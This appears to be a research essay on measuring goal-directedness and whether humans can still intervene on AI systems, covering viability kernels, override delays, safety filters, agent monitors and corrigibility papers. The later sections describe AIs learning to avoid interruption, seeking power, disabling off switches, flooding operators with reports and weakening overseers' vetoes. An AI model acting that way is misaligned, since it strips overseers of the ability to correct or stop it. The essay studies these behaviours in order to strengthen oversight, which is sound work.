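A simple thermostat illustrates the differences. At each step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The target is any temperature within one degree of 20°C, and the room starts outside that range, between 10 and 30°C. For the other two measures, each decision is worth 1 if it moves the room toward 20°C and −1 if it moves the room away, and the room is too cold as often as it is too warm.

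| System | Basin share | MEG per decision | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | 100% | 0 | undefined |
| Working thermostat | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Thermostat whose sensor is wrong one time in five | 100%, given enough time | 0.19 | 1 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

The ball has only one "action" in each state, so its MEG is log 1 = 0. The random, actual and best policies are therefore the same, which makes GD zero divided by zero. The basin share doesn't depend on the alternatives, so it is the same for the ball as for the working thermostat.

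With the faulty sensor, the room moves toward 20°C in four steps out of five and eventually gets there from any start. But each decision is weaker evidence of a goal, so MEG is lower. GD is still 1 because the thermostat makes full use of a poor sensor. With the wires reversed, the thermostat reliably does the wrong thing, so it is highly directed according to unsigned MEG.

The analyst's choices can change these scores. If the thermostat's decisions count as responses to the sensor reading instead of the true temperature, the faulty thermostat's MEG rises to 0.69, since its decisions always fit the reading. If the ball's direction of motion counts as a decision, the ball also scores 0.69.

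The basin measure avoids some of these choices because it needs no utility function, list of actions or estimate of capability. An analyst can therefore apply it to a system without knowing which part makes decisions. The target set still defines a kind of goal, where every state inside it counts as success and every state outside it as failure. Some goals do not fit this form, such as driving as fast as possible, which has no final state to reach because a higher speed would always be better.

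### Empowerment and the ring world

Treating the ball's motion as a decision confuses movement with control. Ioannis Tsiokos built a small simulated world to study this kind of error in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*. It combines a robust viability kernel with empowerment, a measure of how much a system's actions can change what happens later. From a starting state, empowerment is

max over p(α) of I(α; Y)

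where α is a sequence of actions, p(α) is the probability of choosing each sequence, Y is the later outcome, and I is the information that the actions carry about the outcome, in bits. If four sequences lead reliably to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits. If every sequence leads to the same place, it is 0.

In one test, an external schedule determined the next state and the system's actions had no effect. Wrongly modeling the schedule as the system's action gave an empowerment of 1 bit, while modeling it as part of the surroundings gave 0. The ball's mistaken MEG score of 0.69 is also one bit, expressed in natural logarithms (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). An analyst can detect the error by setting the supposed action directly and checking whether the outcome follows; in this test, nobody inside the system could set the schedule.

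The main experiments use a ring of positions. The system can move left, move right or repair internal damage, and its actions draw on a limited budget. The kernel calculation counts only actions that the budget can cover. In the full version, the kernel had 64 states, and the median empowerment over two steps was 1.66 bits.

Without the repair action, the kernel was empty. In another version, Tsiokos removed a clock that changed how far each move went. Empowerment dropped to 1.12 bits, but the kernel still had 64 states, so its size did not reflect the loss of control. With the clock, moving left and then right could lead somewhere different from moving right and then left, which gave the system more outcomes to choose from.

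Median empowerment also rose with skill. Tsiokos gave the system three skill levels, with fewer unintended moves at each higher level, and the medians were 0.73, 1.00 and 1.34 bits. In a further experiment, empowerment and kernel size fell to zero together as damage became more frequent and repairs required more resources. The paper sets empowerment to zero whenever the kernel is empty, which weakens this agreement as evidence.

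Tsiokos makes no claim about goals, and points out that a system can have high empowerment and be aimless, or pursue a narrow goal with little empowerment. The thermostat can either heat or not heat, which gives it 1 bit of control over the next temperature whether it follows the dial or switches at random. Empowerment covers all the choices the system could make, while the closed-loop basin depends on the ones it does make.

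### Whether the behaviour occurs because of the goal

A system can reliably reach a target for reasons unrelated to the target. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. They rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on performance, which is evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to the layout of particular grids.

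They then placed a useless key in the grid. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. A basin measure for the goal square would have given the model a nearly perfect score. To detect its attraction to the key, the analyst would have had to add the key to the list of possible targets.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests need supporting evidence from a model's internals. They recovered a rough map of the grid and parts of the model's plan from its internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with both. Rajcic and Søgaard are more doubtful. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The two results are compatible because a network's activity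 while it works on a task can contain information that is hard to read from its weights.

An analyst without access to a system's internals can move the goal, reverse the effect of an action, or add a tempting alternative, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The basin measure does not include these causal tests. A large basin is good evidence that a system will be hard to divert from its target, which matters to anyone who has to stop it, whether or not the target is its goal.

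## Finding the states from which a human can still intervene

Someone who may have to stop a system needs to know how long they will be able to stop it. In the six-state example, the intervention set was {1, 2} only because the human could take over every choice immediately. Usually the AI keeps acting while the human notices a problem, decides what to do and acts. The system may leave the viability kernel before the human intervenes, so a viable state can still give the human too little time.

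### The AI acts first, then the human

The calculation has two stages. The analyst first finds the viability kernel for the human's controls, which contains the states from which an immediate takeover would succeed. The analyst then works backwards through the delay, during which the AI still chooses the actions:

H₀ = Viab(K)
Hₖ₊₁ = { x ∈ K : f(x, a) ∈ Hₖ for every action a open to the AI }

Hₖ is the intervention set for a delay of k steps. If the system starts in this set, it stays within bounds throughout the delay and is in the kernel when the human takes over, whatever the AI does in the meantime.

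In the six-state system, H₀ is {1, 2}. With a delay of one step, state 2 is no longer in the set because the AI can move to state 3 before the human takes over. State 1 is still in the set because the AI can only stay there or move to 2. With a delay of two steps, the AI can go from 1 to 2 to 3, so the set is empty.

If the analyst knows the AI's policy, only the action the policy would take has to lead to Hₖ, so the set can be much larger. An AI that always chooses the lowest-numbered state open to it never leaves {1, 2}, so the human can intervene from either state after any delay, as long as the AI keeps to that policy. Both versions assume that the AI cannot lengthen the delay or disable the override.

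A system can cross some limits, such as a monthly budget, and come back. For these limits, the analyst can let H₀ contain every state from which the human can return the system to the kernel, and drop the requirement that the system stay in K during the delay.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and each step can add to the delay before an intervention takes effect. The available indicators can lag behind events, people can hesitate over a decision, and an action can come at the wrong moment. They argue that even someone with enough power to act can lose control if they have too little time to react.

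### The cart with a delayed override

Suppose an AI drives the cart and pushes it toward the nearer danger as hard as it can, until the human's override takes effect after a delay τ. The override switches the AI off and lets the human push. If the cart is moving right at speed v, then during the delay it travels vτ + τ²/2 and speeds up to v + τ. The human then brakes fully, which takes another (v + τ)²/2. The cart stays on the track if

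x + vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/2 ≤ 1

which simplifies to

x + v²/2 + 2vτ + τ² ≤ 1

When τ = 0, this is the edge of the kernel. Half of the 2vτ term is the distance the cart covers during the delay, and the other half is the extra braking distance for the speed it gains. A cart at rest needs only τ² of extra room, so a short delay matters much more for a fast cart.

| Delay τ | Furthest from the centre for a cart at rest | Top speed from x = 0 | Share of the kernel's area |
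|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With a delay of τ = 1, the human can save the cart only if it is at rest exactly in the centre. With a longer delay, the human cannot save it from any state, even though the human's push is as strong as the AI's and the AI stops resisting once the override takes effect.

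The states from which a human can still intervene depend on the point from which the delay is measured. Suppose the delay of 0.5 consists of 0.3 for noticing, 0.1 for deciding and 0.1 for acting. The top speed from the centre at which intervention still works is 0.58 if the human has yet to notice anything, 1.04 if they have noticed but not decided, and 1.22 if they have already decided. An analyst who measures only how quickly the switch works will get 1.22 and overestimate what a supervisor can do.

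The top speed also depends on what the AI does during the delay. It is 1.00 if the AI lets the cart coast for 0.5 units of time, and 1.21 if the AI brakes at half strength.

A badly chosen alarm can leave the human no time to respond. Suppose the cart starts at rest in the centre, the AI pushes right, and an alarm sounds when the cart is halfway to the end. By then the cart is moving at speed 1 and needs the whole remaining half to stop, so only an instant response would save it. A human with a delay of 0.5 needs the alarm to sound by the time the cart reaches x = 0.125, when its speed is 0.5. A good alarm must therefore account for speed as well as position.

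### The last moment to react on a road

If no one intervened, the AI in this example would drive the cart off the track after 1.41 units of time. To prevent this, the override has to take effect by 1.00, and the human has to start reacting by 0.50. Engineers who work on automated driving call 1.41 the time-to-collision and 1.00 the time-to-react.

In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff define the time-to-react as the longest a car can continue on its current path and still have an evasive path available. To find an upper bound, they pick a moment on the current path and compute a set that contains every state the car could reach from there without a collision. If the set is empty by the end of the planning period, the car has no escape from that moment or any later one on the path, so a binary search can narrow down the earliest moment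 for which the set becomes empty.

In the first example, a car travels at 20 metres per second on a two-lane country road with an obstacle in its lane. It can accelerate at up to 10 metres per second squared in any direction. The upper bound on the time-to-react was 0.8 seconds, and a separate program found an evasive path that began at 0.7 seconds. With finer time steps, the two numbers were 0.79 and 0.72 seconds. For a car turning left at a junction at 7 metres per second, they were 1.1 and 1.0 seconds.

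Which number to use depends on the purpose. Söntges and colleagues designed the upper bound for systems that should override the driver only when a crash is certain, so that the driver keeps control as long as possible. Someone who wants to know when a human must act needs the lower number, because an escape is known to exist until then. Even that number may be too optimistic, because the model treats the car as a point that can accelerate equally in every direction, and the evasive path has to be free of collisions for only three seconds.

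Human drivers usually need much longer than 0.7 seconds to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how people take control back from an automated car. One earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times are measured from the request, so they exclude the time the car takes to detect that the driver needs to take over.

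The analyst can set τ to a delay that, say, 99% of responses stay below, rather than to an average, and state that percentage with the result. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a limit based on the mean would leave many drivers without enough time. For the cart, suppose the delay is usually 0.5 but sometimes 0.75. A cart at rest at x = 0.7 is inside the intervention set for the usual delay but well outside it for the longer one.

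Drivers also need time after they take over. Liang and colleagues divide the time a car should allow into the takeover time and a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the studies where they could separate the two, the takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended buffer was 6.00 seconds. These correspond to the cart's delay and braking time. Researchers recommended totals ranging from 5 to 15 seconds.

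A larger safety margin does not always help, because drivers who get the request very early may see no danger, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the timing of the request to the driver and the situation.

An automated car can use reachable sets to decide when to call for help. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) consider remote supervisors who take over when a self-driving car joins a motorway. The system calls a supervisor if the joining car and a car on the motorway could both reach the merging point within the time a human needs, which they set at 5 to 8 seconds. A car that starts at 25 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared could cover 150 metres in 5 seconds and 264 metres in 8. With the longer allowance, the system therefore calls a supervisor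 for cars much further away, so more supervisors are busy at any moment. If all are busy, the next car has to wait.

After a crash, engineers can calculate the last moment at which it was avoidable and check whether an alarm would have sounded before then. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) does this for recorded collisions by working back to the point where no evasive path remained. The calculation uses the recorded movements of the other vehicles, which a driver could not have known in advance. The last avoidable moment also matters for judging how driving models react to an object placed in the car's path, which *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests. With half a second's notice, braking could not have prevented the collision in 22% of cases in one data set and 28% in another, so a model that hit the object in those cases had not necessarily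 reacted badly.

### What else the human needs

A human who has enough time may still be unable to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and lists five things a person needs in order to intervene. The second column of the table below translates each into the terms of the calculation.

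| What the human needs | What changes if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Authority | The human has fewer controls, so the kernel shrinks |
| Skills | The human's actual policy takes the place of the best control |
| Situation awareness | One action has to work for every state the human thinks possible |
| Willingness | The override may never come |
| Coordination | The delay grows while people settle who should act |

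The kernel assumes perfect braking. If a startled operator brakes the cart at only half strength after a delay of 0.5, the highest speed at the centre from which the operator can still intervene falls from 0.58 to 0.34. The analyst should start the backward calculation from the operator's closed-loop basin instead of the kernel.

The intervention also has to be feasible, meaning that it is available and affordable and addresses the risk at hand. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. When they filled it in for the hiring case, they found that two people shared the job of overseeing the system and that each might leave it to the other. These trials tested whether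 the template was practical but did not measure how much harm the oversight prevented.

### When the human can let go again

A successful intervention may keep the system within bounds only as long as the human continues it. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues developed a classification for managing the Earth system that separates this case from one where the human can eventually stop. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) restates the classification in terms of viability kernels and capture basins.

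They distinguish a system's default dynamics, meaning what happens if nobody manages it, from the management options. Two kernels then form the basis of the classification:

Shelter = Viab(K) using only the default dynamics
Manageable region = Viab(K) using the default dynamics and every management option

Kittel and colleagues write about climate and the economy, not AI. The table applies their work to AI, so "default dynamics" means the AI running alone and "management" means human action.

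| Region | What is possible there | With an AI as the default |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays within bounds with no management | The human can leave the AI alone |
| Glade | Management can bring the system to a shelter without leaving the bounds | The human has to act but can stop later |
| Lake | Management can keep the system within bounds forever, but every route to a shelter goes out of bounds | The human must either keep intervening or accept a temporary violation |
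| Backwater | Management can keep the system within bounds forever, but no route leads to a shelter | The human can never hand control back |
| Trench | The system can never get back within bounds | Intervention comes too late |

The first four regions make up the manageable region. A trench lies entirely out of bounds. A cart that is still on the track but certain to leave it is in what Kittel and colleagues call an abyss.

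If the AI uses the half-strength brakes from earlier, its shelter is 71% of the kernel. The rest is a glade, because a human can brake fully until the cart stops and then return control to the AI. If the AI instead always pushes right, there is no shelter and the whole kernel is a backwater. The kernel is the same size in both cases, so we can't tell from its size whether the human will ever be able to stop intervening.

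Lakes arise only if the system can leave the bounds and return. Suppose a company's ordering system starts placing bad orders. Staff can keep the losses within limits by checking every order, or restore an older version, which would stop all orders for a day and break the limit on outages. Kittel and colleagues call this choice the lake dilemma. In some lakes, the choice has a deadline. If the backup of the older version expires on Friday, waiting until Saturday leaves the staff in a backwater.

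In the climate model of *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), timing can decide whether the economy still needs management. If the stock of knowledge about renewable energy is large enough at a turning point, the economy moves into a shelter, where management can stop. Otherwise, the economy can stay within its limits only through repeated management.

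The calculation counts a backwater as viable because it assumes that management can continue forever. But Gaube and colleagues point out that people find it hard to stay alert through long periods of passive monitoring. A shelter is easier to rely on, but it holds only for the AI's present policy, so retraining the AI could remove it.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

A working off switch does not guarantee that the human can intervene, because the system continues to change after the AI stops. For a system whose default is "AI off", the shelter is the set of states from which the system stays within bounds with nobody steering. If the switch is the human's only control, the intervention set contains only the states from which the system is certain to be in this shelter when the switch takes effect.

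The frictionless cart shows how small the intervention set can be. With the AI off and no brakes, a moving cart keeps rolling until it leaves the track, so only carts at rest are safe to switch off. If the switch takes any time to work, the AI can start a resting cart moving before the switch takes effect, so the intervention set is empty even though the switch never fails. If the switch also applies full brakes, the set for a delay of 0.5 is 40% of the viability kernel.

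Designers can therefore enlarge the intervention set by changing what happens after the AI stops. Automated cars have a minimal risk manoeuvre for this purpose, a fallback that brings the car to a stable halt. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) studies sharp evasive manoeuvres as a further fallback for hazards that threaten the car. Where the car halts also matters, because a car that completes its manoeuvre on a railway crossing is still in danger.

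Dependence on the system raises the same problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough, along with detection and systems spread over many machines. If a hospital relies on an AI to set drug doses, switching it off is safe only if staff can set the doses themselves. The paper also treats interrupting a harmful process and recovering from it as separate steps, and either can fail without the other failing.

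Other interventions let the system continue its task afterwards. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a car that parks itself. The driver could pause it while a group of children walks past, take the wheel briefly to avoid tree roots, or tell it to turn sooner on this occasion. The car then resumes parking. Pausing works well here because a parking car is slow and almost always safe to stop. It would be dangerous on a motorway, where the human needs a control that slows and steers the car.

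### A filter that acts only at the boundary

Where humans are too slow, an automatic safety filter can do part of the job. It lets the AI act freely until an action would take the system out of the safe set, and then substitutes a safe action. With the safety value function V from earlier, the rule for an AI that proposes action a in state x is:

apply a, if V(f(x, a)) ≥ 0
otherwise apply the u that makes V(f(x, u)) largest

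If the system starts in the kernel, at least one action always passes this test, so the filter can keep the system safe whatever the AI proposes. The filter also interferes as little as possible. When the AI pushes the cart to the right, starting from rest at the centre, the filter does nothing until the cart reaches x = 0.5 at speed 1. The filter then brakes fully, and the cart stops exactly at the end of the track.

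Waiting until the last moment leaves no room for error. If the brakes have only 90% of expected strength, the cart needs 0.56 to stop instead of 0.50 and runs off the end. If the filter acts while the calculated braking margin is still 0.1, the cart stops at 0.95 with the same weak brakes. The filter's calculations also take time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the computation a fixed time limit. The program starts with coarse time steps and halves them in each round, so longer runs give more accurate results.

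The filter changes what the AI does without changing what it steers toward. At the end of the track the AI still pushes right, so the filter has to block every push. The cart is then in a backwater, with the filter in the role of the human.

A filter built on the viability kernel also weakens the human as a backup, because it lets the AI take the cart all the way to 1. With a delay of 0.5, a human can save a cart at rest only if it is within 0.75 of the centre, so if the filter fails when the cart is at 1, the human cannot respond in time. Engineers can avoid this by using the human's intervention set as the filter's safe set. This works for this cart because full braking at the edge of the smaller set moves the cart back inside, but the AI can no longer use the outer part of the track.

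### Counting a stopped agent as viable

Filters for AI agents that use software tools are harder to build, because nobody has an equation for what such an agent does next. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose tracking statistics of the agent's behaviour instead. Their Agent Viability Framework requires continuous monitoring, advance warning of violations, and automatic interventions that can only tighten restrictions. The state includes how far the agent's recent actions have drifted from its usual ones and how differently the system treats groups of people. The constraint set contains the states in which each measure is below its threshold. A program called the Autopilot can keep the thresholds unchanged, tighten them, or stop the agent.

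They prove that the viability kernel for this arrangement is never empty. The proof uses a rule much like the safety filter's, which stops the agent at the boundary and otherwise lets it continue. But they first enlarge the constraint set to include every state in which the agent has been stopped. This makes the kernel non-empty by construction, because the Autopilot can always stop and a stopped agent always counts as viable.

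The same definition would make the frictionless cart viable from every state, because an operator could press the off switch at any speed and the cart would count as within bounds even as it rolled off the track. Marín and Chaudhary call their theorem "deliberately weak" and say they do not model what happens after a stop, when a human takes over the recovery. The theorem shows that the Autopilot always has a permitted action. To show that a human can still intervene, they would also have to show that the state after stopping is within the original limits or that someone can bring it back within them.

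They discuss a stronger result, that the agent could stay within the original limits without being stopped. This would require tightening to work faster than the agent's behaviour drifts, which they leave as a hypothesis to test.

Their method for advance warning can also overstate the time left. It combines three margins into a weighted average, fits a straight line to recent values and calculates when the line will reach zero. In a worked example, an agent assesses loan applications and gradually starts to reject more people from a minority group. After 300 applications the average margin is 0.76, and the fitted line reaches zero after 1,219 more. But the fairness margin alone would enter its warning zone after about 157 more applications and run out after 181. The average stays high because the other two margins are healthy. The safety value function avoids this problem by using the smallest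 margin, and fitting the line to the fairness margin alone gives the correct answer of 181.

Marín and Chaudhary describe the longer estimate as conservative, but someone deciding when to act needs an estimate that errs on the short side. They acknowledge that the average gives distant predictions when only one margin is failing, and their system also tracks each margin separately. In the example, the Autopilot intervenes at application 300 because the difference between groups has passed a separate target.

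A second example shows what happens when the state leaves out history. An agent attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each below the review threshold. The average margin stays healthy throughout, but a separate rule applied to the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer.

Both examples are calculations with assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary leave quantitative evaluation to later work, in which they plan to measure detection rates, false alarms and delays. Testing the stopping rule would also require interrupting agents partway through realistic tasks and checking what they leave behind, such as a payment that has left one account but not reached the other.

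## When the AI system can change the human's ability to intervene

The intervention sets so far rest on the assumption that the AI cannot lengthen the human's delay or disable the override, and the larger ones also assume that its policy stays the same. A system that learns, plans or gains influence can break these assumptions. In the six-state system, retraining the AI to choose the highest-numbered state instead of the lowest changes the intervention set for a two-step delay from {1, 2} to the empty set, even though the states and moves stay the same. An AI that sends the cart's operator too many routine reports might raise the delay from 0.25 to 0.5, which would shrink the intervention set from 67% of the kernel to 40%.

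A system can learn to avoid intervention without having any goal that concerns the human. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and brings it in, and the robot gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is therefore only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, where nobody interrupts it.

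### Why keeping options open is often optimal

Planning can have a similar effect. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best across many possible goals. Their model has finitely many states, and a goal is a reward function R that gives each state a reward. The AI follows an optimal policy, which collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the AI's power in a state s as

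POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the AI could collect from s under R. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the AI is already there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state where the AI can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

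The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment, meaning that the options one action leaves open include a copy of the options another leaves open. Then, if a reward function makes the narrower choice best, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that makes the wider choice best. Suppose switching off leads to one final state, while staying on lets the AI choose among nine others. If reward depends only on the final state, and each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is optimal for nine reward functions in ten.

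This matters for the intervention set because switching the AI off removes its other options. When a human can do this, the best policy for most reward functions prevents it if possible.

The theorem is based on counting possible reward functions, but training does not pick one at random, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that such theorems are still far from showing that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad uses himself as an example: money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI might not pursue power at people's expense even if power would be useful to it.

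An AI can shrink the intervention set without causing any catastrophe, since avoiding one off switch is enough. Thorstad's point about competing values applies to small cases like this too. Whether the AI avoids the switch depends on what else it values, and designers can try to influence those values.

### Treating the AI as an opponent

Computing the robust viability kernel requires no assumptions about the AI's motives, because everything the AI can do is treated as a disturbance. Retraining, deception or a change of goal cannot invalidate the result as long as the AI's influence stays within the assumed limit. But the kernel is empty once the AI's influence exceeds the human's, as with the cart when D is greater than 1.

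The limit also has to cover influence that the AI may gain later. Suppose the motor starts at D = 0.2 and the AI can strengthen it by 0.1 per unit of time. After 8 units the motor is as strong as the human, and after that it is stronger. The robust kernel for an unlimited period is therefore empty from the start, even though the human is then five times as strong as the motor.

The analyst can deal with this by adding D to the state and limiting it. If the human can hold D at 0.5, for example by refusing further upgrades, the kernel keeps at least 71% of the area it would have without the AI. The human then has to stop the upgrades within three units of time, even if the cart is standing safely in the centre.

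An empty kernel gives little guidance about which AI to use, because the kernel is empty for any AI with a strong enough motor, whether that AI would push the cart off the track at once or never touch it.

### Giving the AI a reason to defer

Concern for people's welfare may not be enough to make an AI accept intervention. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an AI that is certain of its goal and sees no benefit in being corrected. The chance that people will use their veto makes such an AI less likely to achieve almost any goal. A goal of promoting human welfare rules out killing people, but the AI could still make them less likely to object. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to 100 overseers in a population of 8 billion affects only one person in 80 million. Clark notes that the argument does not apply to an AI that is uncertain about its goal.

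*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an uncertain AI of this kind. A robot is considering an action with value U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot aims to get the human as much value as possible. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

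Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let a human decide who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The human's decision is useful because the human blocks the action exactly when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action's utility U could be either positive or negative.

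People make mistakes, and if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the value of deferring in this example falls to 6 − 10e. More generally, if the robot assigns probability p above one half to the action being good, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). The robot therefore defers only if e is less than 1 − p, its own estimated chance of being wrong if it acts. A robot that assigns 99% probability to the action being good defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

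For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from deferring:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Learning reduces σ², so a robot that defers when it is new may stop deferring once it learns more about what people want.

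Sometimes it is right for the robot to bypass the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Designers cannot simply keep the robot uncertain, because that would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision, which is a limitation for planning systems. If the robot could learn about U in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

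### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong study what an AI learns from interruptions. In their design, when someone presses the button, a separate policy temporarily chooses the AI's actions. They call an AI safely interruptible if past interruptions don't prevent it from learning the behavior that would be best with no further interruptions.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate for an action using

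reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)

A related method called Sarsa instead uses the next action actually taken. If an operator forces that action, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the situation that led to the interruption and learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates with an action it would have chosen itself. They leave open whether every method that adjusts a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, a common method of this kind, as not safely interruptible by default.

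The proof for Q-learning requires the AI to keep trying every action in every state, so the button cannot always work during training. In one schedule that meets the conditions, the AI ignores a press at step t with probability 1/log t, which is 14% at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. The operator can press again, but this adds to the delay.

The proof also assumes that the AI can get from every state to every other. The six-state system violates this assumption because it cannot recover from failure. Many uses of a viability kernel involve irreversible failures, so the result applies to the learning problem mainly when mistakes can be undone and therefore matter less.

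### Ranking deference above the task

Corrigibility means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five criteria from earlier work. The AI must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the button, not try to get itself shut down, make sure that any AI it creates is corrigible too, and otherwise pursue its task. He proposes an AI that maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with a higher weight for each score nearer the top:

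| Score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Deference | waiting for a human's approval before acting |
| Switch access | leaving the chance that the switch works unchanged |
| Truthfulness | sending only true messages |
| Caution | barely changing which other goals are achievable |
| Task | doing the job well |

The weights are far enough apart that the task score can never make up for a violation of the other four. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this AI waits even when the human makes many mistakes.

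He extends the guarantee to several rounds and to AIs that create copies of themselves, provided that the copies inherit the same scores. The guarantee also allows for errors in learning the scores and in planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights and B is the largest possible task reward, one condition implies

(2γ/(1 − γ)) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) < α₄

The first four weights add up to more than 4α₄, so 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4 and γ below 1/9. A reward two rounds ahead then counts for less than an eightieth of a reward now. The theorem therefore does not cover AIs that plan far ahead, which have the most to gain from avoiding a future shutdown.

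The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. For γ = 0.05 and ten rounds, it multiplies the error by more than 500 billion. Another part of the theorem concerns a meter of lost control that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the AI commits no violation, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of the meter passing 0.5 within ten rounds is at most 98.8%.

Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check an AI after an attacker has changed it. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any computer program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do. The earlier method of removing states round by round avoids this problem because it works with a finite list of states.

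Nayebi gives a randomised test whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the description when the number of steps to inspect is fixed. Random tests can miss rare failures, as can the sampling used to estimate basin shares.

### Counting the options people have

Another approach rewards an AI for preserving options. Early versions measured the AI's own options. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an AI for actions that leave it unable to reach states it could otherwise have reached. Attainable utility preservation, published by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli in 2020, gives the AI a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. Nayebi's caution score adapts this idea to an AI that does not know the exact state. But an AI could lock a person in a room and keep the key without losing any of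 its own options.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the person's options instead. Heitzig also developed the classification of shelters and backwaters described earlier. The power of person h in state s is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, summed over possible goals g

A goal is a set of states the person might want to bring about, and V(s, g) is the probability that they succeed if they try, given how the AI behaves. The exponent ζ is above 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more. A person who can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty has a power of 3 bits. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives a power of 0 bits. Empowerment, the capacity measure described earlier, is also in bits but doesn't involve goals.

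The calculation assumes that people plan as if the AI will take the worst action it has not ruled out. The AI can therefore increase people's power by making binding commitments, such as labelling a button and always following the label.

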